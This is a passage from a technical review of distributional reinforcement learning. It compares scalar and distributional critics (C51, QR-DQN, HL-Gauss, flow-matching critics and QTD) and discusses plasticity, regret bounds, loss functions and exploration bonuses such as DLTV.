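where f is another network with random weights. The sine makes the targets vary sharply from image to image. After every 5,000 training steps, the researchers drew a new f and raised b, from 0 to 8, 16, 24 and finally 32, to imitate returns that grow as an agent improves. Adding a constant should not make the task harder in principle. Yet over 30 seeds, the squared-error network became slower to fit each new set of targets, while networks trained with two-hot or HL-Gauss targets tended to reach the same error whatever the value of b. HL-Gauss did better than two-hot.

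Each image had a single correct number, so there was no return distribution to learn. The classification networks had one advantage, because their grid ran from −40 to 40 and so covered all the later targets from the start. The experiment may also mix loss of plasticity with the simpler problem that squared error has trouble fitting targets with a large average. In Imani and colleagues' work, even a new network found sine waves harder to fit with squared error when their average height was large. Training a new network directly at b = 32 would separate the two effects.

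In their third experiment, Farebrother and colleagues returned to Atari and trained agents offline with SARSA instead of Q-learning. Offline SARSA takes each next action from the dataset, so it evaluates one fixed policy, while the policy Q-learning evaluates changes with the critic. With SARSA, most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared.

This is the most informative of the three results. Cross-entropy limits the gradient just as much under SARSA, so small gradients alone cannot explain the gain from HL-Gauss. The changing policy is a plausible explanation, but switching to SARSA also removes the maximum from the target. Taking a maximum favours overestimated actions, and in offline training it can select actions that the dataset hardly covers. HL-Gauss might help with those errors as well as with the changing policy.

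### Noise, resets and normalization

HL-Gauss also lost its advantage over squared error when Farebrother and colleagues made the Atari games deterministic. If random environments damage plasticity, that could explain both results. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested part of this idea in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) by training SAC agents on three simulated robot tasks with random noise in the observations or actions.

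They measured plasticity at intervals during training. They took the network's current predictions, shifted each by a random amount between −1 and 1, and trained a copy of the network briefly on the shifted values:

plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

A network that reduces the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8.

On the four-legged running task, most agents that did no better than random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity, and more observation noise made this outcome more common. On the easiest task, a two-legged walker, noise instead helped the networks stay plastic. Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks, and its overall advantage grew with observation noise. In the worst case, though, the main problem was that the critic's values grew out of control, which Bordne and Biedenkapp distinguish from a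 gradual loss of plasticity.

The link to HL-Gauss is therefore possible but weak. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested only scalar critics. Also, the randomness in the Atari tests came from sticky actions, which are closer to their action noise, and the advantage of resets did not grow as action noise increased.

Other methods can keep a critic responsive without changing what it predicts. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that keep a pretrained policy fixed and learn only a small correction to its actions. The correction is often scaled down to about a tenth, so the critic has trouble detecting its effect on the return. Two ways of normalizing the critic's layers made it much more sensitive to the correction and sped up learning by similar amounts. Ma and colleagues concluded that a distributional critic was unnecessary,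 because the correction mainly shifted the average return. The setting is narrow, but the result shows that a simpler change to the critic may solve a problem that seems to require richer predictions.

### One flow-matching critic, two targets

The strongest evidence against the distributional explanation comes from *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, 2026), which studies flow-matching critics. These critics compute a value in several small steps, starting from a random number z. At each step, the network outputs a velocity that determines how far and in which direction to move the current estimate.

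To train the network toward a target y, the agent picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and finds the corresponding point on the line from z to y:

x = (1 − t)z + ty

It then trains the velocity at that point toward y − z with squared error. If z is 2 and y is 10, the target velocity is 8. Four steps of 0.25 time units each would move the estimate from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and 10.

Different starting numbers can lead to different final values, so a flow-matching critic can represent a whole return distribution. Several research groups had built such critics for that purpose. Agrawalla and colleagues kept the network, the number of steps and the other settings fixed, and compared two targets:

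- **Distributional:** r + γ × one random output for the next state
- **Expected value:** r + γ × the average of several random outputs for the next state

If the next state's return is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the distributional critic trains sometimes toward r and sometimes toward r + 2γ, while the expected-value critic always trains toward about r + γ.

The table gives results for four offline tasks from OGBench, with the expected-value critic first in each pair.

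| Task | Success | Average predicted value | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze, large | 52% / 30% | −180 / −170 | 0.2 / 4.5 |
| Ant maze, giant | 86% / 74% | −190 / −200 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
| Moving two cubes | 72% / 72% | −130 / −130 | 1.1 / 6.3 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 94% / 94% | −170 / −170 | 0.3 / 2.3 |

The distributional critic learned a wider spread of returns, but it never achieved a higher success rate. Both critics predicted similar averages, so a large error in the average does not explain the difference. This comparison is a cleaner test than comparing C51 with DQN, because only the target changed.

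The comparison covers only four tasks and gives no error bars. The settings came from earlier work on the expected-value critic, so they may have suited the distributional critic less well. Flow critics also estimate the average from random samples, and a wider distribution makes that estimate noisier. With eight samples and the variances for the large humanoid maze, the standard error would be about 0.75 for the distributional critic and 0.16 for the expected-value critic. This noise could explain some of the loss in performance.

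On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues' best agent combined a flow-matching critic with a distributional target. The result above suggests that the flow itself may have produced much of that agent's gain. But the flow cannot explain why their simpler quantile critic, which had no flow, also beat the scalar critic.

### Dense supervision and repeated computation

Agrawalla and colleagues attribute the success of flow critics to repeated computation combined with dense supervision, which trains the critic at many points along the path from the random number to the value. An ordinary critic is trained only on its final output.

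A single fixed target shows why this could help. If y is 10, the correct velocity at estimate x and time t is (10 − x)/(1 − t). On a path that starts at 2, the estimate should be 6 at t = 0.5, and the correct velocity there is 8. If an earlier error has put the estimate at 7 instead, the correct velocity is 6, which still brings it to 10 in the remaining half unit of time. Later steps can therefore correct earlier errors. Agrawalla and colleagues proved that, if the learned velocities pull nearby estimates together strongly enough, the effect of such errors shrinks as the number of steps grows.

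They tested this by running the early steps with an outdated copy of the network. When the outdated copy ran the first quarter or half of the steps, the success rate stayed the same or rose on two of three tasks. But on the medium humanoid maze, it fell from 98% to 43% when the outdated copy ran only the first quarter, so the repair is unreliable.

The same structure may protect plasticity. When a target changes, later steps can absorb part of the change, so the features don't have to change as much. After 500,000 training steps, the researchers froze all but the last two layers of each critic and continued training. Ordinary critics, including versions with residual connections or a transformer, fell to almost no success on nearly every task. Flow critics recovered to about the level of unfrozen ones on all but one task, and remained competitive on that one.

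Taking several steps and predicting the velocity at each one both seem to matter. After freezing, a flow critic with one step was more stable than an ordinary critic but less stable than a flow critic with several steps. Another version took several steps but predicted the final value at each one instead of the velocity. It learned not to use the current estimate, and its performance fell to about that of an ordinary critic.

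Agrawalla and colleagues also give a theorem for linear critics, in which a flow critic can follow a changing target by reweighting fixed features, while an ordinary critic must change its features. This contrast comes partly from the theorem's assumptions, which freeze every weight of the ordinary critic but leave some of the flow critic's weights free, so the freezing experiments are better evidence.

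As with HL-Gauss, the difference depended on how the targets moved. With ordinary bootstrapped training, the features in the flow critic's second-to-last hidden layer shrank, but the ordinary critic's did not. With SARSA or with fixed targets computed from complete returns, the two critics' features behaved alike. HL-Gauss and the flow critic are quite different methods, and neither needs to model the return distribution, but both seem to help most when the policy being evaluated keeps changing.

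### What carries over to C51 and quantile agents

The flow experiment refutes the general claim that predicting the distribution improves any critic, but it is weaker evidence about C51. If flow critics already have a way to keep their features useful, a distributional target may help them little. DQN has no such mechanism, so the same target could still help it. C51 also calculates its average exactly from 51 probabilities, which avoids the sampling noise of a flow critic.

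The closest equivalent for C51 is Farebrother and colleagues' comparison with HL-Gauss, which also changes only the target. HL-Gauss scored higher and its features did better in linear probes, so neither gain required learning the return distribution. C51 did outperform two-hot, however, so its spread of returns may still help.

Quantile agents are harder to judge, because neither HL-Gauss nor the flow experiment separates the effect of their predictions from the effect of their loss. The frozen-feature tests do not cover quantile critics either.

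Some recent evidence still favours richer distributions. In *φTD*, Mousseau, Kastner and colleagues (2026) compare return distributions through their frequencies, much as a sound can be described by its component tones. This lets a critic learn distributions that earlier methods could not represent, such as mixtures of continuous ones. They found that the added flexibility can improve performance in large-scale deep reinforcement learning. This suggests that the shape of the distribution can matter, although a new family of distributions also changes the gradients that train the network's features, which could explain the improvement.

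## More accurate estimates of the average from limited data

Easier optimization and better features can help only a critic with hidden layers, so they cannot explain the advantage that Rowland and colleagues found for quantile learning in tables. For agents that must generalize, a separate body of theory proves that fitting the whole distribution can reduce the data needed to find a good policy.

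### Updates that ignore the size of the error

Ordinary temporal-difference learning (TD) stores one value V(x) for each state under a fixed policy. After a transition from x to x′ with reward r, it makes the update

V(x) ← V(x) + α[r + γV(x′) − V(x)]

Quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD) is the tabular counterpart of QR-DQN. It stores m quantiles for each state, at the levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), and updates each one by

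θᵢ(x) ← θᵢ(x) + α[τᵢ − Fᵢ]

where Fᵢ is the fraction of the m targets r + γθⱼ(x′) that lie below θᵢ(x). The average of the m quantiles is the value estimate.

The TD update is proportional to the error. The QTD update depends only on how many targets lie below the current quantile, and the term in brackets is always between −1 and 1. With a step size of 0.1, an error of 1,000 moves the TD estimate by 100 and any quantile by at most 0.1.

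Suppose the current state and the next state both have two quantiles, at 0 and 2, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. TD estimates the value of each state as 1.

| Reward | QTD targets | Change in TD estimate | Changes in the two quantiles | Change in their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1.8 | −0.01 | +0.025 and −0.025 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,001.8 | +99.99 | +0.025 and +0.075 | +0.05 |

A single extreme reward can distort a TD estimate for many updates. A smaller step size reduces the distortion, but it also slows learning from every other transition. QTD can use a larger step size because its updates don't grow with the size of the error.

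The same limit slows learning when the estimate is far off and the data are reliable. If the true value is 100 and the estimate starts at 0, QTD with a step size of 0.1 needs at least 2,000 updates, because its average moves by at most 0.05 per update. In a deterministic environment, TD with a step size of 1 reaches its target in one update.

### The bias from a finite number of quantiles

With suitably decreasing step sizes, TD converges to the true average. QTD generally converges to something slightly different, because m quantiles do not determine a mean. If all rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, the error that remains after unlimited training is at most

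(Rmax − Rmin) / (2m(1 − γ)²)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, returns range from 0 to 10, and this limit is 0.39 with 128 quantiles and 3.1 with 16. The actual bias is often far smaller than these worst cases.

The bias arises because the average of a few quantiles can differ from the mean. For example, a return that is 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 has a mean of 1. With one quantile, the estimate is the median, 0. With 16 quantiles, two levels lie above 0.9, so the estimate is 2 × 10/16 = 1.25. With 128 quantiles, 13 levels do, and the estimate is about 1.02. Bootstrapping then carries such errors from state to state, which is why 1 − γ appears squared in the formula. If transitions are deterministic and the reward noise is symmetric, the median equals the mean, so even one quantile can give an unbiased estimate.

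### Nine small environments

Rowland and colleagues compared QTD, using 128 quantiles, with TD in nine environments that combined three patterns of transitions with three kinds of reward. The transitions followed a fixed cycle of ten states or one of two random networks of 20 states, a sparse one in which each state led to six states and a dense one in which each state could lead to any state. The reward in each state was fixed, had normally distributed noise, or had exponential noise, which produces occasional large values. They tried 40 step sizes for each method and measured the mean squared error after 1,000 updates, averaged over 1,000 runs. The table shows which method had the lower error at its best step size.

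| Transitions | Fixed rewards | Normal noise | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | TD, by far | QTD | QTD |
| Sparse random | QTD | QTD | QTD |
| Dense random | QTD | QTD | QTD |

QTD was more accurate than TD in every environment with any randomness, including those where only the transitions were random. Its accuracy also fell less when the step size was too large. When Rowland and colleagues gave the fixed cycle normally distributed rewards and varied the noise, TD was far better at low noise levels, but QTD's relative performance improved steadily as the noise grew. QTD was substantially better when the rewards were so heavy-tailed that their variance was infinite. It did about as well with 16 quantiles as with 128, but with a single quantile it was less accurate than TD in several random environments.

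The limit on each update could explain all of this without any benefit from learning the return distribution. To check, the researchers built a variant that uses the same kind of update but computes its target from the next state's average return:

r + γ × (average of the next state's quantiles)

The variant's quantiles describe only the randomness of one step, just as two-hot training removes the spread of later returns from C51's target. The variant generally did worse than QTD, and worse than TD in several random environments. On the fixed cycle with normal noise, neither QTD nor the variant has any bias, so the difference in their performance there must come from noisier learning. The variant's updates often had several times the variance of QTD's.

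QTD's estimates fluctuate less because each update averages over many targets. The variant has one target, which lies either above or below the current estimate of the median, so with a step size of 0.1 that estimate always moves by 0.05. QTD has 128 targets, and if 60% of them lie below the estimate, the estimate moves by only 0.01. Learning the full return distribution therefore made the estimate of its average more stable, which is some of the clearest evidence that learning the distribution itself helps.

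The experiments cover only very small tabular problems with a fixed policy. Rowland and colleagues point out that researchers have often tested distributional agents in deterministic or nearly deterministic environments, where QTD's advantage should be smallest. This advantage may therefore not explain the early Atari results, although returns can look random to an agent even in such environments. More accurate averages also may not lead to better actions, because an agent that overestimates every action by 10 still chooses the best one.

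### Regret, small-loss bounds and second-order bounds

Regret measures the quality of an agent's choices directly. The theory usually works with costs instead of rewards and rescales them so that the total cost of an episode, Z, lies between 0 and 1. If Vᵏ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and V* is the lowest expected cost any policy can achieve, then

regret after K episodes = Σ (Vᵏ − V*)

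Standard guarantees for reinforcement learning grow in proportion to √K. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved a small-loss bound for an agent that learns the distribution of costs. Leaving out constants and the complexity of the problem, it grows as

√(K V*) + log K

In *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024) proved that the same agent satisfies a tighter, second-order bound, which depends on variance:

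√(Σ Var(Zᵏ)) + log K

Here Zᵏ is the random cost of the policy the agent plays in episode k. Because Z lies between 0 and 1, Z² is never larger than Z, so the variance is never larger than the mean. A second-order bound therefore implies a small-loss bound, up to a constant.

The table compares these expressions for K = 10,000, assuming that all the policies the agent plays have the same variance as the best one.

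| Cost of an episode under the best policy | Standard | Small-loss | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 9 |
| 1 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 100 | 19 | 19 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability | 100 | 80 | 59 |

These figures compare growth rates and do not predict actual regret. The two terms in the 2023 theorem for one-step problems have constants of 232 and 2,300, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has seen a lot of data.

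The choice of costs over rewards matters because bad policies can have high costs even when the lowest achievable cost is close to zero. If the best achievable reward is close to zero, every policy is nearly optimal, so low regret is easy to achieve. A small-loss bound therefore applies to tasks that a good agent can complete almost every time and a bad one cannot.

For an episode of H steps, the full second-order bound is of order

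H √(dβ Σ Var(Zᵏ)) + H^2.5 dβ

apart from logarithmic factors. β grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate distributions. The eluder dimension, d, reflects how long candidates that agree on everything seen so far can go on disagreeing about new situations.

In offline learning with N transitions for each step, the corresponding shortfall relative to a comparison policy is of order

H √(Cβ Var(Z)/N) + H^2.5 Cβ/N

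where Z is the comparison policy's cost and C is large if the dataset rarely covers what that policy does. With C = 100 and N = 10,000, √(C/N) is 0.1 but C/N is only 0.01. Low variance can thus partly make up for poor coverage.

### Why maximum likelihood adapts

Both papers by Wang and colleagues fit distributions by maximum likelihood, choosing the candidate that gives the observed costs the highest probability. This is also what minimizing cross-entropy does. The proofs measure the mismatch between a true distribution p and a predicted one q by the triangular discrimination,

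D = Σ (p(y) − q(y))² / (p(y) + q(y))

where the sum is over possible costs y. If the true distribution is among the candidates, D shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n with n independent observations.

The next step turns a small D into a small error in the mean. Since p and q both sum to one, subtracting any constant c from every cost leaves the difference between their means unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

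(difference between the means)² ≤ D × Σ (y − c)²(p(y) + q(y))

With c = 0, the sum on the right is at most the sum of the two means, because y² ≤ y. So when costs are low, a given mismatch allows only a small error in the mean, which leads to the small-loss bound. With c halfway between the means, the sum equals the two variances plus half the squared difference between the means. If D is at most 1, rearranging gives

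(difference between the means)² ≤ 2D × (Var p + Var q)

A further step removes the predicted variance:

|difference between the means| ≤ 4√(D Var p) + 5D

If D = 0.001 and the true standard deviation is 0.3, the error is at most about 0.043. If the true cost never varies, the error is at most 0.005. The first term of the bound, which depends on the standard deviation, shrinks as 1/√n and the second as 1/n, so when the variance is low, the bound shrinks mainly at the faster 1/n rate.

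### Where squared error goes wrong

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) simplifies a counterexample by Foster and Krishnamurthy in which squared error cannot achieve the faster rate. An agent sees 10,000 independent situations and the costs of both available actions in each. Each situation has a 1/10,000 chance of being the rare kind and is otherwise common.

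| Situation | Cost of action A | Cost of action B |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 with probability 0.0000125, otherwise 0 | always 0.00125 |
| Rare | 0 or 1 with equal probability | always 0.5 |

A is the better choice in the common situation. The agent has only two candidate sets of predictions. One is correct, and the other is right about B but wrongly predicts that A's cost is 0.0025 in the common situation and 0 in the rare one.

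About one time in six, the rare situation occurs once, A costs 0 there, and A never costs anything in the common situation. The two losses then favour different candidates:

| Total loss on A's costs | Correct candidate | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Log loss | 0.8 | 25 |

Log loss is cross-entropy with two outcomes. For a predicted mean f and an observed cost y, it is

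−y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f)

Under squared error, one coin flip in the rare situation outweighs 9,999 reliable observations, so the agent picks the wrong candidate. It then chooses B in the common situation and incurs about 20 times the lowest achievable cost. Log loss gives much more weight to small errors near 0, where observations have little variance, so the agent picks the correct candidate.

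The example depends on uneven noise and on having few candidates. If every cost were noise-free, the correct candidate would have no squared error, so the agent would not reject it. If the agent could instead predict each situation separately, it would choose the observed average under either loss.

### The assumptions behind the distributional bounds

The strongest assumption is distributional Bellman completeness. Applying the distributional Bellman equation to any candidate distributions for the next state must produce distributions that are also candidates. Ordinary Bellman completeness requires this only of averages.

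A critic limited to normal distributions can fail the condition. If the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and later returns vary little, the correct distribution has two peaks, which no normal distribution can match. A scalar critic would only have to represent the average. C51 generally fails the condition too, because the update moves its atoms to values between the fixed grid points. Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that the success of distributional agents suggests the condition holds well enough in practice, but using the condition to explain that success would then be circular.

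The set of candidate distributions is also usually larger than the set of candidate averages, which raises β and can offset the gain from low variance.

The agents in the proofs choose actions differently from C51. The online agent, O-DISCO, keeps every candidate whose likelihood is close to the best and acts on the one that predicts the lowest cost. The offline agent is pessimistic. Searching through the remaining candidates is computationally hard even in tabular problems. In their survey of loss functions, Wang and colleagues show that a more practical method can achieve similar bounds if the agent has a good offline dataset and can also interact with the environment.

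The search is feasible in contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the agent sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a cost. In 2024 Wang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on three of these problems. Its average cost was lower than a squared-error agent's on all three: 0.683 against 0.708 for house prices, 0.248 against 0.287 for insurance, and 0.862 against 0.890 for images. But they used three seeds, and each difference was smaller than the standard errors. Their 2023 paper reports that a different distributional agent also beat one trained with log loss on the mean alone. Neither experiment tests bootstrapping, because these problems have no later steps.

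### The same guarantees without the distribution

Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proved a small-loss bound for an offline agent that predicts only the average and trains with log loss. Leaving out terms for the discount factor and the set of candidates, its shortfall with n transitions is of order

√(V*C/n) + C/n

This agent needs only the ordinary completeness condition and is computationally efficient if it can minimize the loss efficiently. Ayoub and colleagues also observed that the 2023 distributional proofs, which Kaiwen Wang co-wrote along with this later paper, get their small-loss bound from log loss and pessimism alone. So for low-cost problems, learning the distribution is sufficient but not necessary.

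They tested log loss on a task where an underpowered car must reach a hilltop within 800 steps. The datasets had up to 30,000 random attempts, and some contained just one success. The agent trained with log loss learned a nearly optimal policy even from datasets with one success, while the agent trained with squared error needed more. Both agents used the same features and optimizer. However, the optimizer was not guaranteed to find the best fit for squared error, so part of the gain may come from log loss being easier to optimize.

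The Atari results were inconclusive, because log loss on the mean reproduced C51's gain on one game but not on another. Ayoub and colleagues chose two games on which C51 had clearly beaten DQN offline, and trained DQN with log loss on five datasets for each. On Seaquest, log loss matched C51 and beat squared error. On Asterix, log loss did no better than squared error, and C51 outscored both.

Low variance is harder for log loss to exploit, because it treats each average as if it came from a coin flip. Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, proved that its error depends on f(1 − f), where f is the true mean. For a cost that is always 0.5, this is 0.25, although the actual variance is 0. The survey by Wang and colleagues summarizes the resulting rates for n observations:

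| Training loss | Worst case | Low cost | Low variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the mean | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Log loss on the mean | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n |
| Maximum likelihood on the distribution | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |

The bottom right entry needs careful reading. In the survey's example against log loss, one action always has cost 0.5 and the other is a coin flip with a slightly higher mean cost. Maximum likelihood and log loss are identical for a coin flip, so a distributional agent that simply picked the action with the lowest estimated mean could also choose the coin flip by mistake. The distributional agent's guarantee allows for this by including the variance of the policy it chooses.

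More elaborate losses can adapt to variance while predicting only the mean. Pacchiano (2024), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, modified least squares by grouping observations according to how uncertain the agent still is about them. If the noise has the same standard deviation σ throughout, regret after T rounds grows as

σ√(dT log|F|) + d log|F|

where |F| is the number of candidate functions. The method does not need to know σ. Pacchiano criticized the assumption that the true noise distribution is among the candidates, because in practice it restricts the theory to simple cases such as normal or coin-flip noise. When the variance changes over time, though, the leading term of this bound grows with d instead of √d.

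Li and Jun used a loss based on gambling to obtain a second-order bound for ordinary regression. For each candidate prediction f, a hypothetical gambler uses a rival prediction h to bet on whether outcomes will be above or below f. If f is the true mean, no bet makes money on average. The method chooses the f that minimizes the best gambler's winnings on the data. Li and Jun describe adapting to variance this way as "a free lunch, statistically speaking", but finding the best f and the best bet against it is computationally difficult. Neither this bound nor Pacchiano's covers problems with several steps, so the distributional proofs remain more general.

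### Noisy rewards or low variance?

QTD had its largest advantage over TD when rewards were noisy, and it performed much worse than TD when nothing was random. Second-order bounds, by contrast, improve most on the standard rate when returns hardly vary. The two theories therefore predict gains in different environments, and together they do not provide one general explanation of why distributional agents succeed.

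Part of the conflict arises because the two results compare different things. Rowland and colleagues measured how accurately TD and QTD evaluate a fixed policy in the tabular setting. When the environment is deterministic, TD has no noise to average out, so QTD's small steps only make it slower. The regret bounds concern agents that must explore. A standard squared-error agent of this kind has no prior information that its environment is deterministic, so it explores enough to allow for the noisiest case and keeps trying actions that it could already have ruled out. A distributional agent can learn from the data that outcomes are predictable and rule out those actions sooner. This advantage doesn't carry over directly to C51 or QR-DQN, which explore with ε-greedy policies and don't keep a set of plausible candidates.

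"Low variance" also means low relative to the largest possible cost. If a disaster costs 1,000 and happens once in 1,000 episodes, the rescaled variance is only about 0.001, so a second-order bound is favourable. But QTD with 128 quantiles could miss the disaster, because its highest quantile level is 0.996, and estimate an average cost of 0 instead of 1. Quantile averages work well when extreme values are mostly noise, but not when a rare outcome contributes much of the mean.

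Neither HL-Gauss nor C51 had an advantage over squared error in deterministic Atari games, where a second-order advantage should have been easiest to see. This result is closer to the pattern for QTD. However, the agents used neither quantiles nor the exploration methods in the proofs, so the Atari results do not test either theory directly.

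## Exploration

In most comparisons between scalar and distributional critics, each agent collects its own data, so the agent with the higher score may have learned from better data. A distributional critic could improve the data by accident, because it estimates average returns slightly differently and so leads the agent to try different actions. An agent could also use the distribution deliberately, for example by favouring actions whose returns are widely spread. C51, QR-DQN and the standard version of IQN don't do this, so of these two effects, only the first could help explain their lead over DQN.

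### Accidental differences in the data

A small change in a critic can greatly change the data an agent collects. If two actions have estimated average returns of 1.00 and 0.99, an error of 0.02 can reverse the agent's choice and lead it to a different part of the game. This explains why the data differ, but explaining a gain in performance also requires a reason why a distributional critic's errors tend to lead the agent to useful data.

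Exploration cannot explain the gains on recorded Atari games, but it could add to them when agents act for themselves. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the distributional critic's lead shrank once the agents began acting in the environment. This hints that exploration adds little, since collecting better data might have widened that lead. However, agents that already succeed on most attempts have little room to improve.

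### The categorical loss as an exploration bonus

The most developed case for an exploration effect comes from *The Benefits of Being Categorical Distributional* (2021), which Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of (Categorical) Distributional Loss*, later revised and extended. They split C51's target into a part that carries the average and a part that carries everything else. If p is the target histogram and E is the bin that contains its mean, then

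p = (1 − ε) × (all probability on E) + ε × μ

Here μ is the histogram left over, and ε is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the ε of ε-greedy. For μ to have no negative probabilities, ε must be at least 1 minus the probability that p gives to E. Up to a constant factor, the cross-entropy loss for a prediction q then becomes

−log q(E) + [ε/(1 − ε)] × H(μ, q)

where H(μ, q) is the cross-entropy between μ and q.

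The earlier three-atom target puts probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on returns of 0, 1 and 2, so its mean is 0.9. If each atom is the centre of a bin one unit wide, the mean falls in the middle bin, which has probability 0.1. The smallest allowed ε is therefore 0.9. The leftover histogram μ has probabilities of 0.556, 0 and 0.444, and the second term of the loss has nine times the weight of the first.

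Sun and colleagues proved that minimizing −log q(E) gives the same answer as minimizing squared error as the bins become very narrow, if the critic is flexible enough. They therefore credit C51's advantage over a scalar critic to the other term, which they call uncertainty-aware regularization.

That inference is too strong, because two losses can have the same minimum and still train a network very differently. On the CT images, for example, there was a large gap between one-hot and squared-error training. The decomposition also works for HL-Gauss, whose leftover histogram reflects only a bell curve that the designer chose. HL-Gauss outscored C51 on Atari with sticky actions, so a regularizer can be useful without information about the environment's randomness.

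The link to exploration appears when they turn to actor-critic agents. They propose that the actor maximize

Σ E[r + γ f(H(μ, q))]

where f is any increasing function. The extra term resembles the bonus that SAC pays for random actions, but it rewards the actor for reaching situations where the critic's predicted distribution has fallen behind its target. The critic then trains on those situations and catches up.

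However, an ordinary distributional agent has no such bonus. Its critic minimizes the cross-entropy and its actor maximizes the average return, so nothing directs the actor toward situations where the cross-entropy is high. Sun and colleagues call the effect implicit, but none of the agents in their experiments adds the bonus to its reward.

The bonus is also a flawed measure of what the agent has yet to learn, because cross-entropy includes the randomness of the target as well as the mismatch between target and prediction. For a fair coin that gives a return of 0 or 2, even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.69. A critic that puts only half its probability on 1 for a lever that always gives 1 has the same cross-entropy. The bonus would therefore be the same for the coin and the lever, even though the agent has nothing more to learn about the coin.

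### What the experiments measured

To test the regularization term, Sun and colleagues trained C51 on eight Atari games with μ instead of p as the target, and set ε to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. As ε fell, performance moved from C51's level toward DQN's. They attribute this to removing information about the distribution beyond its mean.

The agent may instead have done worse because the formula distorted its target. Lowering ε removes probability from the bin at the mean, which widens the remaining target, and the spread around that bin grows in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives a proper distribution only if at least 90% of the probability lies in that one bin. μ also still contains information about the average. In the three-atom example, its mean is 0.889, almost the same as the original 0.9.

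Experiments on simulated robots compared a plain actor-critic agent with versions that added SAC's bonus for random actions, a distributional critic, or both. In some tasks the two additions together did better than either alone, and in others they interfered with each other. In *Advances in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (2024) reports that with a C51 critic, the combination helped on Walker2d and HumanoidStandup, but the two additions may have interfered with each other on the other five tasks, with five seeds each.

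The interference could arise because both additions increase exploration and the agent ends up exploring too much. It could equally come from how the two additions affect the critic's training. The experiments recorded scores but not which states the agents visited, so the results are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The failures of the C51 critic raise the same difficulty. Sun lists Humanoid and Walker2d as tasks on which it did worse than a scalar critic, and presents an agent that interpolates between the two critics as a remedy for over-exploration. Sun, Jiang and Kong's 2022 paper on optimization had attributed C51's poor results on the same tasks to a poor approximation of the returns. Scores alone are not enough to test the exploration explanation if it can account for both better and worse results.

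A more direct experiment would train a scalar critic on a distributional agent's experience, and a distributional critic on a scalar agent's experience. If the distributional agent collects better data, the scalar critic should improve when trained on it. The current evidence that categorical agents explore better by accident is weak. Sun and colleagues list when and why distributional learning may be harmful among the open problems.

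### Bonuses for widely spread returns

One problem with deliberately using the distribution to explore is that its spread mixes the randomness of outcomes with uncertainty from limited training. Early in training, a wide predicted distribution may mean that the critic hasn't learned much, while later it mostly reflects real randomness.

Suppose a slot machine pays 0 or 20 with equal probability, and the agent has played it 10,000 times. The average payout is 10 and the standard deviation is also 10, but the agent's estimate of the average has a standard error of only about 0.1. A second machine always pays 12. If the agent adds one standard deviation to each average, it compares 20 with 12 and keeps playing the worse machine indefinitely.

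*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows how a fixed bonus for spread can fail, using a problem with ten slot machines. The best machine's rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and those of the other nine had a standard deviation of 5. An agent with the fixed bonus favored the noisier machines and did badly.

Their remedy is to multiply the bonus by a factor that shrinks over time:

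cₜ = c √(log t / t)

In the theory of quantile regression, errors from limited data shrink at this rate. With c = 1, the factor is about 0.03 after 10,000 plays. The agent then values the first slot machine at 10.3 and the second at 12, so it switches to the second. In the ten-machine problem, the shrinking bonus did much better than the fixed one.

They also changed the measure of spread. A chance of an unusually high return is a better reason to try an action than a chance of an unusually low one, so they counted only the upper half of the distribution. With N quantiles θ₁ to θ_N in increasing order, the measure is

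σ₊² = (1/2N) Σ (θ_{N/2} − θᵢ)², summed from i = N/2 to N

and the agent picks the action with the highest value of Q(x,a) + cₜσ₊. They called this method decaying left truncated variance, or DLTV.

Two actions with four quantiles each show the difference. Both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 12.

| Action | Quantiles | Mean | Variance | σ₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance of a large gain | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 12 | 2.83 |
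| Small chance of a large loss | −4, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

An ordinary variance bonus would treat the actions alike, while DLTV favours the first. In Pong, the distributions that QR-DQN learned were mostly asymmetric, so the choice of measure matters in practice. The slot-machine test used to support DLTV is hard to interpret. DLTV's upper-half measure beat ordinary variance when payouts were asymmetric, but Mavrin and colleagues had given the best machine a long lower tail and the others a long upper tail. The bonus should therefore have favoured the wrong machines, and they do not explain why it helped.

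### DLTV on Atari and in a driving simulator

Mavrin and colleagues compared DLTV with QR-DQN on 49 Atari games, with 40 million frames and three runs per game. DLTV did better on 12 of 14 hard games, with notable gains on Venture, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. Its average gain in total reward collected during training was 483% over all 49 games.

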